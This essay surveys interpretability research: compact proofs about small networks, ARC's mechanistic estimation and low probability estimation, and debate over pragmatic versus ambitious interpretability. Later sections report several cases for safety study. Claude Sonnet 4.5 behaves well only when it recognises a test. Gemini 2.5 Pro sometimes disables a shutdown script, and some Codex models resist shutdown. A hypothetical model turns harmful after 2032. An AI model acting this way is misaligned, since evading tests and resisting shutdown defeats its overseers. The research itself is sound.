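The last column of the table shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true.

The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that turns each of 64⁴ sequences into 64 output scores. This leaves 64⁴ × 64 = 2²⁴ × 2⁶ = 2³⁰ values unexplained, or about a billion. The cubic proof breaks the network down into five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴.

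This is a huge reduction, but the starting point makes it look more impressive than it is. The network's 8,320 weights already describe its behaviour. Even the variants that leave the fewest values unexplained leave about 2¹², half the number of weights.

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to give weaker bounds, because they were shorter and simplified the network more. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues conclude that one has to judge an explanation by the bound and the proof's length together.

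Compact proofs are most impressive when brute force is infeasible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Small errors that multiply

The drop from 70% to 28% comes mostly from errors that are tiny but would take a lot of computation to prove tiny. It has little to do with how well the network works.

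The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly the same because the last number hardly matters. The table is therefore close to rank one, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of a single row. Singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns that add up to a table. The largest is about 620 times the second largest, so a single pattern describes this table very well.

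However, the network stores this table as a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the steps that a short proof has to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore took the main patterns out of each matrix and tried to bound what was left.

In the units of the table, one step up in size raises a number's score by about 7. When Gross and colleagues multiplied the leftover matrices together, the product changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most about 2, which is too little to make the head score 59 above 60. Bounding each leftover matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives 47 by one standard method and 2,670 by another that needs less computation. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error of 2,670 could put the numbers in any order, and a proof that uses this bound establishes nothing.

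The bounds are so loose because each assumes the worst case, in which each of the four matrices stretches exactly the direction that the previous one stretched. The real leftovers mostly don't line up this way, but there seems to be no short explanation of why. A cleverer method brought the bound down to about 6, but it requires multiplying some of the matrices. The version that avoids this gives about 97 for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. An error of 97 is too large to rule out that the head attends more to 47 than to 60, so the proofs that need the least computation establish very little.

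Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors, and tested whether the errors were structureless. They replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random numbers that had the same distribution, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference in a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The network's figure was 1.85, about four standard deviations above the random average.

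So the unexplained part did have some structure. The errors were larger for larger numbers, probably because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up, so the network can make larger errors there without getting the answer wrong. This structure is harmless, but anyone who assumed the unexplained part was random would have underestimated the error by almost 30%.

In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross named randomness as the biggest obstacle to proofs about larger networks and suggested two remedies. If the noise does nothing, further training might remove it. If it is a by-product of other useful circuits, one can't remove it, but one might rearrange the network so that the circuits avoid each other systematically rather than by luck. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right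 angles, but confirming this means checking every pair, whereas a rule for choosing the directions could guarantee it. Gross had not yet met an obstacle that looked fundamental.

### A failed proof can reveal a gap

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to decide between rival explanations of how trained networks combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given any two of these, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

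Earlier researchers had proposed two mechanisms for this task. In one, the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. In the other, its neurons sort permutations into families called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and rule out whole families at a time. Wu and colleagues found a structure that neither account included. In the simplest case, the network has learned five evenly spaced points that the permutations shuffle among themselves, and it has a neuron for every pair.

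If this account were exactly true, the network would treat all 14,400 possible inputs alike, and checking one of them would be enough. To turn the account into a proof, the program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's in the idealised network, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from those scores. The real network is proved correct on an input if the margin is larger than this bound.

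Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45% of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran about three times faster than brute force. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0%. A program based on the coset explanation guaranteed only 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound and found that many departed from the paper's account in one of two ways. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks with neither departure, the average bound was 91.7%.

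Experiments on the networks' internal activity had not revealed such gaps. Supporters of the coset explanation had run a series of these experiments, and Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results still favored the coset explanation.

But a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account correctly describes a property of individual neurons. It yields no useful bound because it doesn't specify how the neurons work together, and possibly also because Wu and colleagues made harsher assumptions than necessary when they translated it into a program. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because luck or wishful thinking can't produce one.

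### Larger networks

Since then, researchers have tried to reach larger networks by proving less about each one, or by automating the proofs.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that circuits in small image classifiers agree with the full network on every image within a small distance of some given images. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used an existing verification program to check that the two sets of outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount.

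They compared these circuits with ones they had found the usual way, by testing sample images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the usual circuits stayed within the permitted difference throughout the region. All of the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On a standard set of small photographs, the certified circuits had 19 components on average and the usual ones 16. However, finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a usual one.

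Hadad and colleagues also carried out a form of worst-case ablation, in which the parts outside the circuit could take any combination of values that they could take on images in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits that had passed ablation with zeros or averages also passed this test. The rest had therefore passed the ordinary test only because of the replacement values used.

Worst-case ablation also solves a problem with finding small circuits. Under an ordinary test, adding a component to a circuit that passes can make it fail. Someone who removes components one at a time may therefore stop at a circuit that fails if any single component is removed, even though it would still pass if two were removed together. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the test covers a wide enough range of replacement values for the omitted components. That range already includes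 the values an added component would produce, so adding it can't make a passing circuit fail.

These guarantees cover small neighbourhoods of particular images, whereas Gross and colleagues covered every possible input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* had already extended compact proofs to networks with a layer of ordinary neurons, but people still had to write each proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this, and applies parts of it to TinyStories-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof starts from the score that the model would have if the reconstruction were perfect, then bounds the error layer by layer:

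error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two sets of activations. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.01 × 3¹⁰, or about 590. This is the same problem as with the four matrices, but with more factors to multiply.

The researchers obtained informative bounds within single MLP layers, but none for the whole model. Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. On average, only 30% of the activity that features contributed to a neuron came from the strongest feature. Penalising these overlaps when training the crosscoder raised that share to 80%, but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. Proofs would then have fewer interactions to bound, but the remaining error is too large for a useful guarantee.

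*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and certified circuits are still limited to small models. For compact proofs, the largest networks with a useful guarantee about their overall performance were trained on a single mathematical task. TinyStories-33M is several thousand times larger than the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has proved anything of interest about the model as a whole.

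### Whether proof is too much to ask

ARC, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks proof is too strict a standard for explanations. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total will usually be around 1 in size. If all the signs agree, it will be 100. A proof has to rule out that worst case or allow for it, even if nobody has reason to expect it, and there may be no short argument that rules it out. ARC would rather presume that the effects are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Gross and colleagues also suggest relaxing the standard in this kind of way as one way around compounding errors.

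A defender of proof can reply that the connections nobody has found are the ones to worry about. Training selects weights for their joint effect, so there is no general reason to expect the parts of a network to be unrelated. The leftovers in the four matrices looked like noise but differed measurably from random numbers. Yip and colleagues found a working signal in a part of their network's activity that a researcher could easily have discarded. The hidden structure was harmless or helpful in both cases, but a worst-case bound would have been valid even if the structure had been harmful.

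Gross gives another reason, which is that a powerful AI system rewarded for convincing explanations may learn to write ones that only sound right. A proof is harder to fake because, in the method of Wu and colleagues for instance, a false explanation can loosen the bound but can't invalidate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value compact proofs because such proofs can test a mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity at once, whatever method produced it.

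The theorems proved so far concern only average accuracy. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The remaining errors could still be disastrous. Filan put this worry to Gross, who replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into groups and bound the worst case in each. One can therefore use the same method to give dangerous inputs more weight, or to seek a guarantee that no input of a certain kind fails, though the resulting bounds might be much worse.

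The defence is convincing about what a good proof would achieve, but less convincing as a reason to reject every explanation without one. The cubic proof establishes 95.3% and the proof requiring the least computation establishes 28.3%, yet both use the same explanation of how the networks find the largest number. The lower figure reflects a limit on how well we can check that explanation with little computation. If we accepted a gap only when we had a tight and short proof about it, we would have to say that this simple and apparently correct account hardly explains the networks at all. It seems more reasonable to treat a tight bound as sufficient for tolerating a gap, but not necessary.

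A loose bound is useless to someone who needs to rule out a hidden interaction, and not just to understand the network, however good the explanation behind it.

### What a proof about the 432-parameter network would need

ARC's network is much smaller than those of Gross and colleagues, but its inputs make proofs harder. Each input is a sequence of ten real numbers instead of four whole numbers. Even at 32 bits per number, there are 2³²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check one by one. Random sampling gives no guarantee about the untested sequences.

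A proof could ignore the overall scale of the ten inputs. The network only multiplies by weights, sums and applies ReLUs, with no constants added, so doubling every input doubles all ten scores and leaves the answer the same. The proof would still have to cover the other nine dimensions.

A proof would most naturally start with neurons 2 and 4, which have already been proven to compute the running maximum when their weights are rounded. It would also have to bound how far the true weights and the faint signals from the other 14 neurons can push the sum of neurons 2 and 4 away from the maximum over ten steps.

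The 11 undescribed neurons are the main obstacle. A worst-case ablation does at least as much damage as an ordinary one, so given Keane's results, setting all 11 to their most harmful values would probably leave a bound close to zero. Under this view, these neurons have to be explained before the proof is given.

Keane's 90 matrices might provide part of that explanation, but a proof would have to limit how much the eight numbers they leave out can change the scores. No such limit will cover every sequence, because when the second- and third-largest numbers are almost equal, a tiny change in either alters which answer is correct. The proof would have to count these near-ties as failures, which would lower the bound by their share of all sequences.

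How high the bound must be depends on the question. A proof that the network is right at least 50% of the time would be enough to show that it does better than chance. ARC's challenge requires an accurate estimate of the 95.3%, not a guaranteed bound, so a winning answer might still fail by this standard.

Even a perfect lower bound on accuracy would not be enough to explain why the network scores 95.3% rather than 99%, since a network that is right 99% of the time is also right at least 95.3% of the time. The explanation would also need a second theorem of the same form, with f equal to 1 for wrong answers, to prove that the network fails on at least, say, 4% of sequences.

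## The view that the unexplained part may be treated as random until structure is found

ARC presumes that small effects are unrelated. This is a best guess for when nobody can prove a tight bound on what the unexplained part of a network does. Anyone can overturn it by pointing out structure, which the estimate must then take into account.

People already reason this way about the digits of pi, such as the trillionth, which Michael Winer of ARC mentions in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Someone who hasn't calculated that digit should put the chance that it is even at 50%. The definition of pi determines the digit, so it isn't random. The 50% is the probability a sensible gambler with limited time would use to bet.

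Such a guess can be informative. Of the 10,000 digits starting at the trillionth, we should expect about 5,000 to be even, and we should be astonished by fewer than 4,800 or more than 5,200. Someone who insisted on a proof and didn't calculate the digits could probably say only that the count lies between 0 and 10,000.

The same guess would be wrong for the decimals of 1/37, which repeat 027 forever, so two-thirds of them are even. Once someone points out the repetition, we can correct the estimate exactly. Pointing out one pattern is usually much easier than proving that there are none, because the proof has to cover patterns nobody has thought of.

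ARC also conjectures that whenever a sensible default guess turns out to be badly wrong, there is a reason someone could in principle state. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. If this principle were false, one could keep revising the guess and never reach the right answer.

### Estimating without sampling

Winer shows how this differs from ordinary sampling by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

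Suppose we want to estimate the share of numbers that have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 480 of 1,000 numbers checked at random do. A sampler would estimate 48%, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Winer's alternative starts from 50% and presumes that the result for one number doesn't help predict the result for another. Each check then changes the estimate only for the number checked, so the overall estimate falls by about two millionths of a percentage point. The true share is very close to 50%, so the second method is much more accurate here. According to Winer, a 19th-century mathematician couldn't have proved either of its assumptions, but could have used them.

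ARC calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, someone making a mechanistic estimate can't assume they do so on other inputs. They may still choose at random which inputs to check.

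### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as sampling, given the right explanation. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The benchmark is sampling, which means running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is the square root of variance/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045, so 10,000 inputs give a typical error of √(0.045/10,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

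ARC wants to replace this with an estimator, a program that receives the network's weights and an explanation of them. The estimator must achieve a squared error of at most variance/N in about the time it takes to run the network on N inputs. The explanation's length can grow at most in proportion to the number of weights. The same estimator must work for every network with a given architecture, and each network's explanation must work for every N.

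The estimator also has to be mechanistic, because otherwise it could meet the benchmark by sampling. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this is a terrible estimate. ARC responds that there must then be a short explanation of why it always outputs 1, and that the estimator should have received it.

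A logic circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs illustrates why ARC expects such an estimator to keep up with sampling. A rough calculation might suggest that the circuit outputs 1 on 50% of inputs when the true figure is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs would reveal the error. The error might arise because two parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. If an explanation includes this fact, the estimator can calculate the effect.

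The circuit might instead depend on only the first ten of its 100 inputs, and happen to output 1 on about 502 of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason why the number should be 502, so the explanation leaves it out and includes only the fact that the other 90 inputs make no difference. The estimator uses its computing time to check the 1,024 combinations.

If the estimator has time for only 512 of them, it treats the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler that tries 512 inputs. This improvement is modest, which is why the principle requires only a match. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they contain more structure to exploit.

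So far the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could be just the number 95.3%, which the estimator could repeat. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring an estimate of the average output when the context is held fixed and everything else varies. The explanation has to be the same for all contexts, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over randomly chosen ones. A 30-bit context has about a billion possible values. An explanation roughly as long as 432 weights can't list a billion averages, so it has to describe something about the network from which they follow.

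An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which another program follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in about the time that training takes. Winer gives another reason to follow training, based on the belief of most cryptographers that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them afterwards would be hopeless, but a record of how they formed might still help.

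### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC is especially interested in estimating the probability of events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, a problem it calls low probability estimation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising the details so that at least a tiny share of the articles would be convincing, then estimating from the model's internals how often the bad behaviour would occur.

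*Competing with sampling* works through a simplified case. A detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and someone has worked out from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling until all three conditions hold at once would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

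The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a single cause, such as the model's belief that it is 2032, produces all three conditions together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Without independence, one in a million is also the best upper limit we can prove, since three conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does. In ARC's example, somebody has examined the structure and found the conditions independent. Someone who merely hadn't found a connection would get the same 10⁻¹⁸, but relying on it would be much less safe.

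### Carrying cumulants through a random network

ARC's strongest result so far, from May 2026, is about plain networks made only of successive layers of neurons. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes how to estimate such a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of possible activations from layer to layer, summarising it at each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations. The second-order ones are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how closely each pair varies together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero.

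The inputs are independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, so at the start every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero. At each layer, the method calculates how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the ReLUs with polynomials. It tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order. After the last layer, the first-order cumulant is the estimate of the average output.

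A network with three neurons shows where the error comes from. Two receive independent standard normal numbers. After the ReLU, each neuron's output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The third neuron receives the first output minus the second, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If this difference followed a bell curve, the third neuron's output would average √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The correct figure is 0.282. Both outputs are zero a quarter of the time, so their difference doesn't follow a bell curve.

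Tracking higher cumulants can reduce this error. The error also shrinks in wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of signals instead of two, so the distribution of the total is much closer to a bell curve. Leaving out the remaining cumulants amounts to assuming that the neurons have no complicated relationships that affect the answer.

ARC had to be careful about what it left out, because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but each neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. Terms that involve the same neuron several times therefore stay large, and ARC calculates them more exactly. Without this and one other correction, the error did not shrink as the network got wider.

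ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of its method reaches the same average error as sampling with less computation, by a factor of the network's width up to a constant. The proof requires the permitted error to be small, and it covers polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU. It also concerns the average over random weights, so it doesn't rule out hidden structure in any particular network.

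ARC then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, its methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

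The advantage was greater for rare events. ARC changed the last step so that the network output 1 if a signal exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then gave its method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Sampling that many times is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. ARC's method had a relative error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative tested for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

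All these networks are untrained, so it is hardly surprising that one can treat their weights as random.

### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation may fail when weights are trained. In 2025 ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The largest cumulants in these networks needn't be the low-order ones, so the method could discard the cumulants that matter. ARC's alternative includes tables of coefficients that describe the trained function in the explanation, and the estimator must then sum an infinite series based on them. ARC reported substantial progress on this, but not a solution.

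ARC's successes with fully trained networks have been on tiny ones. For a network with 10 parameters, a handful of operations gave the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, a precision that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to reach. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling. People did both analyses largely by hand.

Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested methods for low probability estimation on language models with one to four layers. They chose a word fragment, such as "tree", and estimated how often the model would rank it first on random text. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model about a billion times.

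Their best method based on the model's internals split each set of final activations into two parts and recombined the parts from different runs. Assuming the two parts are independent, a thousand runs yield a million combinations. This method did better than plain sampling, but Hilton reports that it did worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this. Importance sampling doesn't require an explanation of the model.

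ARC has also used its new estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights stop being random. The May 2026 paper suggests treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and leaves this to future work. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which an explanation supplies the structure, and writes that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

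### An explanation for a program to read

By this standard, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as it is useful to the estimator. Someone who thinks explanations must be shorter than what they explain would reject this standard, although ARC also uses surprise accounting, which is closer to that view. A printout of the weights still doesn't count as an explanation, because the estimator already has them.

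The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation. Suppose the training process tried many random networks and kept one whose average output happened to be unusually high. There may be no short way to verify the high average from the weights, so the explanation includes it as a claim and the estimator uses it without checking it. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the program that writes the explanations leads to accurate estimates on average over training runs. Compact proofs, by contrast, don't require accepting unverified claims.

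This view allows an explanation to leave out randomness. A random string of a million bits usually has no description much shorter than itself, but calling it random captures all the structure it has. Winer thinks the best explanations of networks may work similarly, by describing a process that would typically produce weights like the actual ones. An explanation is then complete if only randomness is left, but not if it misses structure, however small the unexplained part looks.

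### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his criticisms to readers. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders would ask what it meant for an argument to have explained a behaviour, and that there was no answer to give them.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is that some regularities have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president and people wrote about him. Studying the weights will not reveal these reasons, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to take some facts about its training data as given.

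It is then unclear where to stop explaining. If we may accept "Obama follows Barack" without explanation, we might also accept "this model behaves well when we ask it to", and never find out that the good behavior is deceptive. Matolcsi also sees a danger in explaining too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A program searching for the best explanation of these facts might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before reaching anything related to deception.

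A long reply from ARC appeared in the comments in 2026. Its writer mentions being back at ARC, so is very probably Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned that year as executive director.

According to the reply, ARC now wants to explain everything about a system that is purely computational. In 2025 it still expected to take some logical facts as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now thinks one should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out games, how much less often a chess-playing model wins after losing its queen. The explanation doesn't have to list every unimportant detail. As with the circuit's 1,024 combinations, the estimator can work out unstructured details when they are needed to answer a question, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones to include.

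ARC accepts some facts as given if they concern the outside world. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. We can therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but not to conclude that a model is trustworthy.

The reply proposes preferring the simpler of such facts instead of drawing a line between what does and doesn't need explaining. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The search should therefore favour simpler facts about the data from which one can derive the model's behaviour.

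In principle, this is a good answer to the question of where to stop. It also makes ARC's position easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess-playing model by calling the behaviour a brute fact. But ARC has not tested the preference for simple facts, and separating facts about the data from facts about the model will, according to the reply, take real work. Matolcsi no longer followed ARC's work closely enough to respond in detail.

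Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

### The verdict on the 432-parameter network

ARC considers its explanation of this network incomplete because it has not turned what it knows into an adequate mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. The explanation would be good enough, even with 11 neurons undescribed, if one could treat those neurons as random and still arrive at 95.3%.

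Treating the unexplained neurons as random is very unlikely to work here. Before any analysis, the obvious estimate of the network's accuracy is 10%, the rate expected from guessing. ARC counts even this as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. It is 85 percentage points too low, so by ARC's principle some structure must account for the difference. The five described neurons supply some of that structure. But if the neurons that help turn stored information into a position behaved like random ones, the network's answers would probably be little better than guesses.

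Cumulant propagation is also poorly suited to this network, which is narrow and recurrent. The method works best on wide networks with few layers and independent random weights. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate even when the weights are random, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure more likely to arise by chance.

The hand-built network doesn't provide an estimate either, because its 99% stays the same for every noisy copy of the trained network in ARC's proposed test.

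ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough. It expects this to require combining analysis of individual neurons with the kind of case-by-case checking that worked on the smaller networks, and leaving most of the work to an algorithm. The resulting explanation might be hundreds of numbers that no person could interpret, but on this view it would still explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

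## The view that a partial explanation is judged by what it is used for

ARC would accept an explanation that no person can read, as long as a program can derive accurate estimates from it. Other researchers have given up on a general standard and argue that how much an explanation may leave out depends on its intended use. In their view, a very incomplete explanation is good enough if it does a useful job better than methods that don't look inside the network.

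Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind set out this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team previously aimed at complete reverse-engineering. It now thinks that some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, and that many minor, messy rules of thumb also affect performance. Research has made little progress on the messy part, and the team is content to ignore it or put limits on it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope as identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

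### A test that had stopped working

The team's main example concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing tests for misaligned behaviour. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" with its activations on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from the activations while the model took the tests again, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presents this simple subtraction as the method that worked and says that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing.

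The researchers needed to know only where in Sonnet's activations its recognition of a test shows up, not how that recognition works. But if the subtraction also changed something related to misbehaviour, it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

The team recommends choosing a distant goal (a "North Star") and a test on today's models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"). For example, the goal might be to catch a future model that is scheming, and the task might be to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a current model. A proxy can mislead, since a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every strategic lie.

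The team also tries the easiest methods first, including ones that ignore the network's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the team added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, so the team did not study its activations. Other researchers later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

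### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged them by how closely a few active features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. A sparse autoencoder can also score well while missing most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports one test on artificial data, where the true features were known, in which three of four designs found only 7–9% of them while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

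Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The weights are learned from labelled examples, and nobody has to understand them.

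Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks absent from the training data. They scored each classifier by the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

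The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower when they were unfamiliar. So the reconstruction left out information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

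Sparse autoencoders did help with one thing. One of the best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But simpler methods can often find such flaws as well, according to Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

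Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that the main experiment did not test whether sparse autoencoders find a complete set of concepts, since even a perfect set might not make a classifier more reliable on new data. Nanda replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders lacked the right concepts, and that several other failures had contributed to the team's change of mind. Marks seems right about the classifiers with few features, but the loss from using the reconstruction is better evidence that something relevant was missing.

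Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for generating unexpected hypotheses, but perform worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with scattered print statements. Each one gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and people who use one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

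Gao's other argument is about future systems. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. An engineer who understands why it works is more likely to notice when a new model breaks a condition the technique depends on.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it precisely, by making tests such as causal scrubbing stricter and seeing whether explanations still pass. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. But the circuit for "Mary" used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, and Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, so it has not yet shown that the same is possible for existing models.

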